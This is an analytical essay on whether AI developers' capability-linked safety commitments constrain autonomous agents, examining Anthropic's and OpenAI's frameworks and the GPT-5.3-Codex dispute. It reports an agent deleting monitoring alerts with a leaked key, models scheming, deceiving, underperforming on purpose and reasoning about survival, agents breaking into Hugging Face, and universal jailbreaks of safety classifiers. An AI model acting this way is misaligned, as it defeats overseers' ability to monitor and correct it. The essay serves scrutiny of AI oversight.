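# Whether responsible scaling commitments can hold back AI agents whose capabilities outrun the means of overseeing them

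## What capability-linked commitments promise, and what it would mean for them to bind

A capability-linked commitment is an AI developer's published promise to apply certain safeguards to a model, or to hold it back, once it reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. Developers set out these promises in safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Both companies wrote their first versions in 2023, when their products were mostly chatbots. They now also build agents, which are AI models that take many steps on their own with tools such as a browser, a terminal or other software. Because an agent can do damage by itself, a developer needs a way to watch it and stop it in order to keep its promise. In 2025 and 2026, several models reached thresholds or came close enough to cause dispute. Those cases are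 the evidence on whether companies hold agents back when the means of stopping them are not ready.

### The parts of a commitment

A capability-linked commitment, such as OpenAI's rule on cyberattacks, has five parts: a threat, a threshold, a test, a safeguard and a consequence.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) considers the threat that attackers who now lack skill or staff could use a model to launch far more attacks. OpenAI worries about attacks large enough to kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or to cost hundreds of billions of dollars. A model reaches the threshold if it removes these bottlenecks, for instance by carrying out a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. To test for this, OpenAI runs automated evaluations with a pass mark that it sets in advance, and can add slower studies by outside experts. Testers use a version of the model that hardly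 ever refuses, so that refusals do not hide what it can do. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, since someone may later find a better way to draw the ability out. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation, so the pass mark alone is not decisive.

The next part is the safeguards, which are any measures that lower the risk from a model, such as refusals, classifiers that block dangerous requests, limits on who gets access, and security around the model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up the model). The last part is the consequence, which makes the document more than a research plan: OpenAI will not deploy the model until the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

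OpenAI has two threshold levels. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger. High calls for safeguards before deployment. Critical also calls for safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. The response to a High finding varies considerably by risk area.

| Area | High threshold, in short | What OpenAI promises at High |
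|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Enables people with basic training to create known threats | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before external release |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks | Security controls; safeguards against misuse for external release; safeguards against a misaligned model for large-scale internal use |
| AI self-improvement | Matches giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as assistant | Security controls |

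A misaligned model acts against its developers' intentions, and internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it. OpenAI asks for safeguards against misalignment during "large-scale" internal deployment only in the cyber row, and it does not define "large-scale".

If a model reaches the Critical level in any of the three areas, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In April 2025 it had not specified them, and it expected to revise the document again before any model reached that level. At either level, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the rival.

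### Where the promises came from

Both companies have since rewritten their early texts, but people still judge the later versions against them. Anthropic (2023) published its first policy on 19 September 2023, drawing on work by the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities. The policy adapted the biosafety levels used in laboratories that handle pathogens, so that more dangerous models required stricter containment. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever it became able to build models before it could meet the requirements of the matching level.

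Anthropic said it would test a model each time its effective compute (training effort, adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold. It aimed to set warning thresholds early enough to leave a sixfold margin before the danger point. If a model had already passed that point, the company would lock down the weights and convene senior executives to decide whether to delete them. It would also manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It called the main requirements "difficult, binding constraints", and in *Responsible Capability Scaling* it described the pledge to pause or delay as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. Anthropic gave up that unconditional pledge in February 2026.

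Anthropic argued at the launch that the rule would give companies a commercial reason to solve safety problems, because they would have to do so before training bigger models. It compared the policy with the testing that car and aircraft makers do before a sale. That comparison is somewhat generous, because aircraft makers test against a regulator's rules rather than their own.

OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which set four risk levels, from low to critical. The company scored each model after applying safeguards. It would deploy only models that scored medium or below, and continue developing only those that scored high or below. The 2025 version dropped the low and medium levels and judged a model's capabilities separately from its safeguards.

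Governments then asked the rest of the industry to make similar commitments. Sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in May of that year. Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk and, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep the risk below those thresholds. More companies had joined by February 2025. However, each signatory sets its own thresholds and may withhold information that is commercially sensitive or whose release would increase risk. The commitments are voluntary and do not designate anyone to enforce them. In comments quoted by Tech Monitor, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed them but said that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them.

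### Why agents strain the design

A chatbot usually causes harm through a person who acts on its answers, such as someone who asks how to make a weapon and then tries to make one. The developer can intervene at the question or at the answer, and the natural time to check that these safeguards work is just before release, because outsiders cannot use the model until then. The 2023 definitions reflect this. OpenAI used "deployment" to mean ways of releasing a technology for impact outside the company, so its limit on deployment did not cover its own staff's use of a model.

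An agent can cause harm directly because it runs commands. It might break into a computer because a malicious user asked it to, or as a step toward a harmless goal. This can also happen before release, during training or testing, or while the developer's employees use the model for their work.

Anthropic anticipated part of this problem in its first policy, which named the danger of a model that "autonomously escapes during internal use". For models at the next level of danger, it promised to keep internal logs for at least 30 days and monitor them for unexpected attempts by AI systems to act in the real world. But it assumed that a model at that level would probably fail to get past even simple security measures to steal its own weights, so the containment rules dealt mainly with human thieves.

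By 2025 that assumption had become hard to rely on. OpenAI warned that a model good enough at hacking to count as High might bypass its sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) or the monitoring around it, and so damage the company's ability to track every other risk. The same ability that triggers the safeguards could then be used to defeat them. OpenAI accordingly keeps separate lists of safeguards for malicious users and for misaligned models. The list for misaligned models includes a monitoring AI that supervises the agent's actions, human approval for some of them, logs that nobody can edit, and tight limits on credentials and internet access.

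Those measures, together with mechanisms for stopping an agent and staff to use them, can be called oversight infrastructure. Speed matters more for overseeing agents than it did for chatbots. Someone who reads a log the next morning can still ban an abusive customer, but can't stop an agent that finished its task overnight. OpenAI suggests testing whether the people who receive a monitor's warnings understand them and act before significant harm occurs.

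In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI later concluded in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that sandboxing alone cannot contain its most capable models. It now trains them without live internet access, monitors every internal deployment that uses tools, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to customers.

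### When capability arrives first

In January, a hypothetical company finishes training an agent that crosses the company's threshold for dangerous cyber capability. The company's monitoring was built for chatbots. Software scans transcripts overnight, and staff read the flagged ones in the morning. The agent completes most tasks in forty minutes, usually before anyone has reviewed its work. A monitor that can block actions before they take effect, with staff on call to respond to its alerts, won't be ready until September. In February, the company's researchers ask to use the agent to help develop their next model. In April, a rival releases a similar agent.

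Some of this delay is hard to avoid. A developer can start on safeguards early, as OpenAI promises to do when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, but it cannot fully test a monitor against an agent that does not exist yet.

The company has three options until September. It can wait, and lose eight months of sales and perhaps some customers permanently. It can restrict the agent, for example to fifty vetted clients, with no internet access and a human approving each command, and accept that this makes it worth much less. Or it can proceed by deciding that the overnight scan is sufficient after all, rewriting the rule, or citing the rival as justification.

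The February request is the difficult one because delaying release does not settle it. The company could truthfully announce in April that it was holding the agent back for safety reasons while hundreds of copies worked on its own servers, under monitoring it considered too weak for customers. The temptation is also greatest for internal use, since an agent that speeds up research helps the company whether or not anyone buys it.

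### What counts as binding

A commitment binds if it makes the developer do something costly that it would not otherwise have done, such as delaying a launch, turning customers away, leaving chips idle, or moving engineers from products to monitoring. These actions are weak evidence on their own because they can have other causes. OpenAI says that its new requirements slow its releases, and there is no particular reason to doubt it, but an embarrassing break-in would make most companies more careful with or without a framework. Chip shortages and legal worries also delay launches. Stronger evidence would be a decision that closely follows the published rule when the company had every commercial reason to go ahead.

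The definition can also miss a promise that binds. If a company builds its monitor a year early because of the promise, it will launch on time, and nobody outside will see a delay. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) claims this kind of success for its earlier versions, which it credits as a "forcing function" for safety work. If the claim is true, those versions did bind in the full sense, but this is very hard to verify from outside.

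Four questions make the definition usable:

1. Did the developer declare that the model had reached the threshold?
2. What did the text then in force require?
3. Did deployment, internal or external, change because of it?
4. Could an outsider check?

Declaring whether a model has reached a capability threshold has become less clear-cut than the early texts assumed. A developer that cannot rule it out may make a precautionary designation, which means treating the model as having reached the threshold without finding that it has. A developer may instead conclude that the model has not reached it. Anthropic (2026) determined in February of that year that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that such judgments were getting harder and were more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

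What the text required depends on the version and on its verbs. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally, and describes the goals in its safety roadmap as "not hard commitments". A company can comply fully with a promise that requires little, and the answer to the third question would still be no.

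Commitments differ in how far outsiders can check them. OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its tests and its reasons for a major deployment, with any redactions it considers necessary. Anthropic commissions an outside review roughly once a year of whether it followed its main procedures. The reviewer does not judge the substance, so the public could learn that the required people signed the required document and still not know whether the safeguards work.

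### The developer as its own judge

Unlike an ordinary contract, a capability-linked commitment has no other party who can complain. The developer makes the commitment, measures whether it has been triggered, decides what its wording means, and can change that wording.

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision on whether to deploy. Leadership also appoints the Safety Advisory Group and can make decisions without it, although the board can reverse them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether a risk assessment is adequate, and the officer settles questions of interpretation. The board approves amendments after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that Anthropic set up as a check on the company. Some of these procedures could stop a launch, but they all depend on people appointed by the company or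 by a body it created.

In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its responsible scaling policy and reported that it had completed one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. The new policy extended the interval to six months. Nobody was in danger, Anthropic volunteered the information, and its reason for the change, that rushed tests are worse tests, was sensible. Still, the episode is a small example of a company loosening a commitment that conflicted with its schedule.

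A revision is not necessarily a sign of bad faith. In 2023 nobody knew what adequate safeguards for a much stronger model would look like, and Anthropic admitted that it was "building the airplane while flying it". Some revisions tighten the rules. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. A revision deserves suspicion when it loosens a rule just as a model is about to reach the old limit. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026 as its models approached or crossed the thresholds in it, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The same announcement said that OpenAI had paused some training and was strengthening its monitoring, so the timing alone does not show whether the new rules would be looser or stricter. OpenAI also keeps a separate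 document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for its legal duties in California and the European Union, where it is no longer the only judge of its own compliance.

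## The first thresholds applied: Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent in 2025

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each released their first model treated as over a capability threshold. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, on 22 May. OpenAI followed on 17 July with ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks such as booking travel and building spreadsheets. Both companies worried that someone with modest training could use the model to make a biological or chemical weapon. Neither claimed to know that its model could really help such a person, but both launched with stronger safeguards than before.

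### What Anthropic could not rule out

Under the policy in force at the launch, Anthropic had to treat a new model as having passed a threshold unless it could show that the model was unlikely to reach it. The threshold in question, CBRN-3, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them.

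According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company's previous top model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the threshold. Opus 4 did clearly better on proxy tasks for weapons work, including tasks about acquiring viruses, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tried. Anthropic released the model before deciding whether it had crossed the threshold. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, was more direct in an interview with TIME, saying of an attempt to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". The journalist Garrison Lovely quotes the interview in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025).

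Anthropic's policy required the stronger safeguards once the company could not show that Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold. In its launch announcement, Anthropic made the step sound more voluntary than it was, saying that it had "proactively decided" on the safeguards and that its policy allowed it to err on the side of caution. However, the company had voluntarily started early, choosing after the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to prepare the safeguards for its next top model whether or not that model turned out to need them.

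### What ASL-3 added

The safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), replaced the lighter ASL-2 safeguards that had covered every earlier Anthropic model. The deployment safeguards must make the model "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" it, and the security safeguards must protect its weights from theft by most attackers.

The main deployment measure was a set of classifiers, which are separate language models that read users' requests and Claude's answers in real time and block dangerous ones. Anthropic worried most about universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions on nearly any question in a field, because it had concluded, after consulting biosecurity experts, that an amateur would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It backed up the classifiers with slower, more accurate monitoring of past conversations, and offered rewards of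 $1,500 to $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak. Customers with a legitimate need could apply for an exemption.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives evidence that the safeguards worked. In a public challenge, people tried to extract answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four managed all eight, and each of them needed an estimated 33 hours or more. This evidence is indirect, because the challenge used earlier classifiers. The ones protecting Opus 4 were smaller, and Anthropic had tuned them to block fewer legitimate requests. At launch they also covered only biological weapons, although the threshold covers chemical, radiological and nuclear ones too. In automated tests, the newer classifiers blocked 99.7% of 10,000 biology prompts disguised with known jailbreak methods,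 which is encouraging but only weak evidence that they would block new ones.

Anthropic admitted that "robust" could be defined more strictly. It took the word to require significant obstacles on the most likely paths to a weapon, and it expected a highly effective public jailbreak to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. That standard is defensible for this threat, because someone who needs months of help gains little from a jailbreak that works for a day, and Anthropic said it could often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days of finding a weakness.

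Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. Employees who needed the model weights now had to use a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. Anthropic also limited outgoing data to make the weights, which are very large files, harder to steal unnoticed. It had expected to need 5–10% of its staff in security and related work, and reported 5.2%.

Outsiders could read a good deal about the safeguards, but they had to take Anthropic's word that it had picked the right routes to a bioweapon to block, which was the central judgment. The public version of the safeguards report leaves out the details of the threats Anthropic considered, as well as its evidence that the safeguards held when other companies hosted the model. Some secrecy is reasonable here, since a full list of routes to a bioweapon would be dangerous to publish.

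### If the safeguards had been late

If ASL-3 had not been ready, the policy would have required Anthropic to reduce the risk promptly, in two stages, rather than simply forbidding a release.

| Stage | Deployment | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Interim measures that give the same assurance as ASL-3 | For example, block some answers, use a weaker model for risky subjects, or make monitoring more sensitive | For example, keep the weights on an isolated network |
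| Stronger restrictions, if interim measures are not enough | Withdraw the model and replace it with one below the threshold | Delete the weights |

Anthropic also promised not to train an equally capable or stronger model until the security half of ASL-3 was in place. These consequences are severe on paper, especially deleting the weights of a new flagship model. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could approve the interim measures. They had to share their plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but did not need either body's consent. Anthropic expected to need the stronger restrictions only rarely. A company under pressure to launch would therefore probably have argued internally about whether its interim measures were good enough.

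### The edit eight days before launch

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers covered by the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees with considerable skill who work for a hostile government. The new version excluded every state-compromised insider and every "sophisticated insider". The policy counts employees as sophisticated, whatever their skill, if they have standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

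Anthropic gives its reason in the policy's changelog. The danger at CBRN-3 is that many people get hold of an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. The few employees who might be able to steal the weights do not change that risk much. ASL-3 security also applied to models that can fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic said the main danger from those models is sabotage by the AI itself from inside the company, which generally does not require stealing the weights.

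Critics objected to both the substance and the timing. Anthropic had not said how many employees the exclusion covered, and it could include a large share of the technical staff if most engineers who work with the weights can request access. The standard still promised strong protection against organised cybercrime groups, which often break in by taking over an employee's account. A company probably can't be safe from those groups without also being fairly safe from its own employees' accounts. The rule requiring a second person's approval partly addresses this, because a thief would need more than one account. Critics also said that thieves might steal the weights for their commercial value and then let them spread, which would give many people an unguarded model.

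The timing made them suspect something worse, that Anthropic's security did not meet the old standard and the company changed the standard to fit. If Anthropic had already concluded that it could not rule out Opus 4 having reached the threshold, it might have been breaking its own policy until the edit took effect. But Anthropic may have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep, or it may have reached its conclusion about Opus 4 only after 14 May, and either explanation would be innocent. Nobody outside the company can tell which of these is true.

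Anthropic's reason is fairly convincing for amateur bioweapons, where the number of people with access matters a great deal. It is much less convincing as an explanation of the timing, because nothing in the argument depends on events in May and Anthropic had revised the same policy on 31 March without making the change. The edit deserves suspicion under the previous section's test of whether a rule was loosened just before a model reached it, but this falls well short of proof that Anthropic broke a promise.

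The March revision had already dropped another promise. In 2023, Anthropic said it would define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Lovely pointed out that it launched Opus 4 without having fully done so. A spokesperson told him that the 2023 policy was outdated, and the company later added that its current policy defined capability thresholds for ASL-4. It did, but it left most of the safeguards for a future update, so Anthropic could say that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4 before readers could see what ASL-4 would involve.

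### ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent was the first product that OpenAI classified as High for biological and chemical risk, Fortune (2025) reported at the launch. OpenAI said in the product's system card, *ChatGPT agent*, that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that it was applying the classification as a precaution.

*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that the agent performed about as well as earlier OpenAI models, such as o3, on the company's tests for dangerous abilities. OpenAI had released o3 without the High label, so its decision to first apply the label to the agent seems to reflect more caution about similar results, or concern about what a model can do once it has tools, rather than a jump in measured ability. The post also observed that OpenAI was relying on its safeguards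 for the first time. Until then, the company could say that its models were safe because they lacked dangerous abilities, and a weak filter would not have mattered much.

OpenAI said it had activated the safeguards its framework requires at this level. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit group that works on nuclear and biological dangers, praised the company in NTI's *Risky Business* for acting without definitive evidence, for extensive testing by outsiders and for continuous monitoring. It left open whether the safeguards would prevent misuse in practice.

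OpenAI addressed the product's agentic capabilities mostly in a separate part of its analysis. ChatGPT agent could type commands into a computer terminal and connect to outside services such as a user's Google Drive. OpenAI started from the controls it had built for Operator, an earlier agent released as a research preview, and added more because the new product had terminal access and would reach more people. It described these additions as mitigations specific to this product. The High designation was based on biology and chemistry, so it did not trigger the framework's safeguards against a misaligned model.

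Elsewhere, OpenAI's framework listed "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long and harmful series of actions without human direction, as a subject for further research. One potential response was a separate report on safeguards against misalignment for any model rated High or above. That response was vague, which mattered more in 2026, when OpenAI and its critics disagreed over what GPT-5.3-Codex's cyber designation required.

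### Precaution as a practice

OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card classified the reasoning version of the company's next major model as High in biology and chemistry, again as a precaution and in almost the same words. Precautionary classification was becoming the normal way to handle an uncertain result, though it had first looked like a response to one unusual product.

There is a good case for putting safeguards in place before it is clear that a model needs them. Anthropic found that determining a model's status takes longer as the model gets closer to a threshold, so a company that waits for proof could sell a dangerous model for months. A precautionary designation can also be reversed, and Anthropic reserved the right to remove the protections if it decided that Opus 4 had not reached the threshold.

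The practice also depends on having the safeguards ready. When a classifier is already running, a company can call a model High with few drawbacks beyond using some computing power and inconveniencing some biologists. But if the necessary safeguard does not exist, the company might have to hold the model back, which gives it a strong reason to decide that it can rule out the danger.

### Why these were the easier cases

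The commitments did lead to real work. The security controls are weaker evidence of this, since a company already has strong commercial reasons to stop rivals and criminals from stealing its model weights. The classifiers are better evidence because they add computing costs and sometimes block legitimate users, and Anthropic seems unlikely to have built them to this standard for commercial reasons alone. Its promise probably did constrain it here, at least by changing what customers could get from the model.

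But neither company faced the problem of the hypothetical developer whose monitor would not be ready until September. Anthropic already knew how to build the classifiers and had started before it needed them. The threat was also slow enough, with an amateur needing weeks of advice, that Anthropic's stronger monitoring could acceptably review conversations after they took place. Neither that kind of review nor a safeguard that fails one day in ten would contain a fast agent well.

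A reader's comment under Lovely's article quoted a warning about Opus 4 from Apollo, an outside group that Anthropic had hired to test the model for sabotage. Apollo found that an early version schemed and deceived so often that the group advised against deploying it. The reader complained that Anthropic had not brought Apollo back to test the final version. Anthropic's policy had no threshold that this finding could trigger. It required a detailed case about misaligned goals only once a model could do the full job of an entry-level researcher, and it left the risk of an AI system working against its operators to future versions of the policy.

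## GPT-5.3-Codex and the dispute over which safeguards were due

OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, an agent that writes and runs software, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity, the only area where a High rating calls for safeguards against a misaligned model during internal use. OpenAI argued that these safeguards were not due, and did not claim to have them ready. It reasoned that the model could not work alone for long enough to be dangerous if misaligned, but admitted that it had no robust test of that ability.

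### How the model came to count as High

In the November 2025 system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI had already predicted that its models would cross the High cyber threshold "in the near future".

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests that a model must pass before the company will consider it High. It must solve problems from professional hacking contests, reliably exploit weaknesses in web applications, and carry out whole attacks on simulated networks. Every earlier model had failed at least one test. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, and succeeded in 80% of the simulated attacks, against 53% for its predecessor. But the simulated networks were easier than real ones, and the model solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in a separate test by Irregular, an outside security firm. OpenAI therefore classified the model as High as a precaution, saying that it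 had no definitive evidence but could not rule High out. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less guarded at the launch, calling GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026).

In one simulated attack, the model set off so many alarms that the exercise blocked it from finishing. It then found a key that OpenAI had accidentally left in a log, used it to enter the alarm system, deleted the alerts and completed the attack. This is evidence that the model could disable monitoring when it had a reason to, but not that it was misaligned, because OpenAI had told it to act as an attacker.

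The designation led OpenAI to monitor customers' conversations for dangerous requests, send some risky traffic to a weaker model, and require frequent users of risky functions to prove their identity. But hired testers found six universal jailbreaks for the monitor in 1,375 hours, and the UK government's AI Security Institute built one in about ten hours. OpenAI launched the model anyway, reasoning that it could still detect and ban people who got past the safeguards.

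### Two readings of one row

The argument over internal use depends on where a few words appear in a table in the Preparedness Framework. The row for High cyber capability lists the risks in one column and the safeguards in the next.

| Column | Decisive words |
|---|---|
| Associated risk | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", models able to bypass sandboxing or monitoring could undermine OpenAI's control of every other risk |
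| Safeguards | "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", for "large-scale internal deployment" |

Critics read the safeguards column literally, to mean that a model rated High in cyber needs the safeguards once the company uses it internally on a large scale, regardless of the model's autonomy. The column already includes conditions such as "for external deployment", so the company could easily have added one about autonomy there if it had wanted to.

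OpenAI reads the two columns together. In the system card, it called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability is combined with long-range autonomy. This reading has some basis in the framework, which tells staff to choose safeguards by first working out how the associated risk could plausibly arise in a particular deployment. If the risk can arise only with an autonomous model, safeguards against it are unnecessary for a model without autonomy.

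The two readings are closer than either side suggested. An appendix to the framework lists five claims that a company could use to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm, and says that one or more of them may be enough. The first is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", so even on the critics' reading, OpenAI could have met the requirement by showing that GPT-5.3-Codex was unable to act alone. The readings differ mainly over what OpenAI should do when it does not know whether the model can act alone. The critics would have it apply the safeguards unless it can show that the model lacks autonomy, whereas OpenAI would apply them only after finding that the model has it. The appendix somewhat favours the critics, since there would be less point in listing lack of autonomy as a way to meet the requirement if models without autonomy were already exempt.

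The ambiguity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework predates the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post written when the document was new, listed misalignment safeguards as "probably" a consequence of High cyber capability. A footnote said that the safeguards might also depend on long-range autonomy, and that this was "not clear".

### What OpenAI had in place internally

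OpenAI had been monitoring its internal models for five months, and its system covered all internal use of Codex through standard tools. But the monitoring was asynchronous, so it reviewed actions after the model had taken them. OpenAI conceded that this did not prevent harm "in the way that would be adequate" for a formal report on the safeguards for internal deployment. OpenAI was in much the same position as the hypothetical company whose overnight scan could not stop a fast agent.

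OpenAI's developers said they had used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to debug the model's own training and manage its deployment. OpenAI did not argue that its internal use was too small to count.

The company could have relied on another claim in the appendix, that the model's values were good enough. It said its monitoring suggested a low propensity for misalignment. Apollo Research broadly agreed, finding low rates of covert deception, but it also found that the model sometimes underperformed on purpose and in some cases reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. The model scored 0.88 out of 1 when Apollo told it to sabotage another model's training, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on what a model is unable to do. OpenAI's argument about autonomy was of that kind, although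 Apollo's sabotage tasks were short and did not measure whether the model could work alone for long.

### The complaint and what followed

The Midas Project, a group that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards that its framework required. It argued that this also broke California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the group also said OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and weaker model had already topped rankings for completing tasks unaided. The group said that if the framework's requirement was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

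The complaint was about a release, but the disputed clause covers internal deployment. Delaying the public launch would not have fixed the alleged breach if OpenAI's staff had kept using the model on a large scale.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was "confident in our compliance". The spokesperson said that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy evaluations and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that OpenAI was calling its criteria ambiguous instead of admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release.

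The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. No public finding appears to have followed, but the office might not disclose an open inquiry. It is also unclear which document the law would require OpenAI to follow. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* states that it is the company's framework under the California law. It has no clause tying High cyber capability to misalignment safeguards, and it describes most of its risk levels for loss of control over a model as "exploratory". The document is undated, so it may not have applied in February. If it did, OpenAI could have violated the Preparedness Framework without violating its legal duty to follow the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

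OpenAI promised to state its intended meaning more explicitly in a future version. In July, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, experts again questioned whether it had properly implemented the same safeguard, Fortune (2026) reported. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced work on stronger monitoring and containment throughout training. The company was also preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). That work followed the break-in and early evidence that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, might be Critical in cyber, so little of it can be credited to the February complaint.

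### A duty that depends on a missing test

OpenAI interprets the safeguards as required when a model meets two conditions, one for cyber capability and one for long-range autonomy. The company has tests and thresholds for cyber capability but only a definition of long-range autonomy. In April 2025 it promised to work on measuring long-range autonomy. Ten months later it still had no robust test or threshold for it, and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model performs by typing commands.

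Without an agreed threshold, no result obliges OpenAI to conclude that a model is autonomous. Even if a stronger model scores higher on every proxy, the company can judge that the scores fall short, so the safeguards become due only if OpenAI decides that they are. The company also has little incentive to finish the test, because under its reading the safeguards aren't required while no test exists. Outsiders can't easily judge autonomy themselves, because OpenAI promises to publish evaluations for its three main risk areas but not for autonomy, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out.

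The evidence on GPT-5.3-Codex was mixed. The model failed Irregular's scenarios and the simulated attacks that most required it to evade defences. But US government testers saw it make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours, and OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

OpenAI made the cyber designation partly because it could not rule out that the model could automate an attack from start to finish. That ability comes very close to OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy, which uses a cyberattack as its example, though the definition also covers tricking people where an attack requires it. It is hard to see how the company could be so unsure whether the model had the first ability and so confident that it lacked the second.

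The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, argued that if OpenAI cannot rule out dangerous autonomy, it should treat the model as having it, just as it did for cyber. The framework does not require this approach, even for cyber, so his argument shows that OpenAI was inconsistent rather than that it broke a written rule. The inconsistency matters because OpenAI already had most of the customer safeguards that the cyber designation called for, but lacked internal safeguards that a finding of autonomy would have called for.

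Later evidence gave more reason to doubt the proxies. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks after it failed in ways that existing evaluations had not caught. The failures show that OpenAI's tests could miss problems that appear only when a model works for a long time, though they involved a different model and so do not show that GPT-5.3-Codex was dangerous.

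### Wording that would have settled it

If OpenAI wanted the safeguards to depend on autonomy, it could have said so in the safeguards column. That would have settled the dispute over the wording, but there would still have been no validated test for long-range autonomy. To address that, the framework needed a default rule, such as "Until a validated test rules out long-range autonomy, a model that is High in cybersecurity counts as having it."

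Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to build monitoring that could block the model's actions, find other adequate safeguards, or keep internal use small. The framework would also need to define "large-scale" with a number, or the company could dispute that term next. Researchers might spend months working under restrictions on a model that turns out to be harmless. But that burden would fall on the company, which could end it by developing the test and would no longer benefit from not having one.

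OpenAI explained what it had meant in the same document that announced the model. It would also have helped if OpenAI had promised that any reinterpretation that loosens a safeguard applies only to models it designates afterwards, and that the stricter reading holds until then. Courts often treat contracts similarly, reading an unclear term against the party that wrote it.

### Whether OpenAI broke its framework

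OpenAI probably breached the framework as written, and the cause was probably a drafting error. The safeguards column contains no condition about autonomy, and the company acknowledged that its monitoring was inadequate for the report it would have needed. Mowshowitz calls the passage unambiguous, which is too strong, because a careful reader found it unclear when it was new. OpenAI's account of what it meant may well be true, since someone could easily have written the condition into the description of the risk and assumed that it also applied to the safeguards column.

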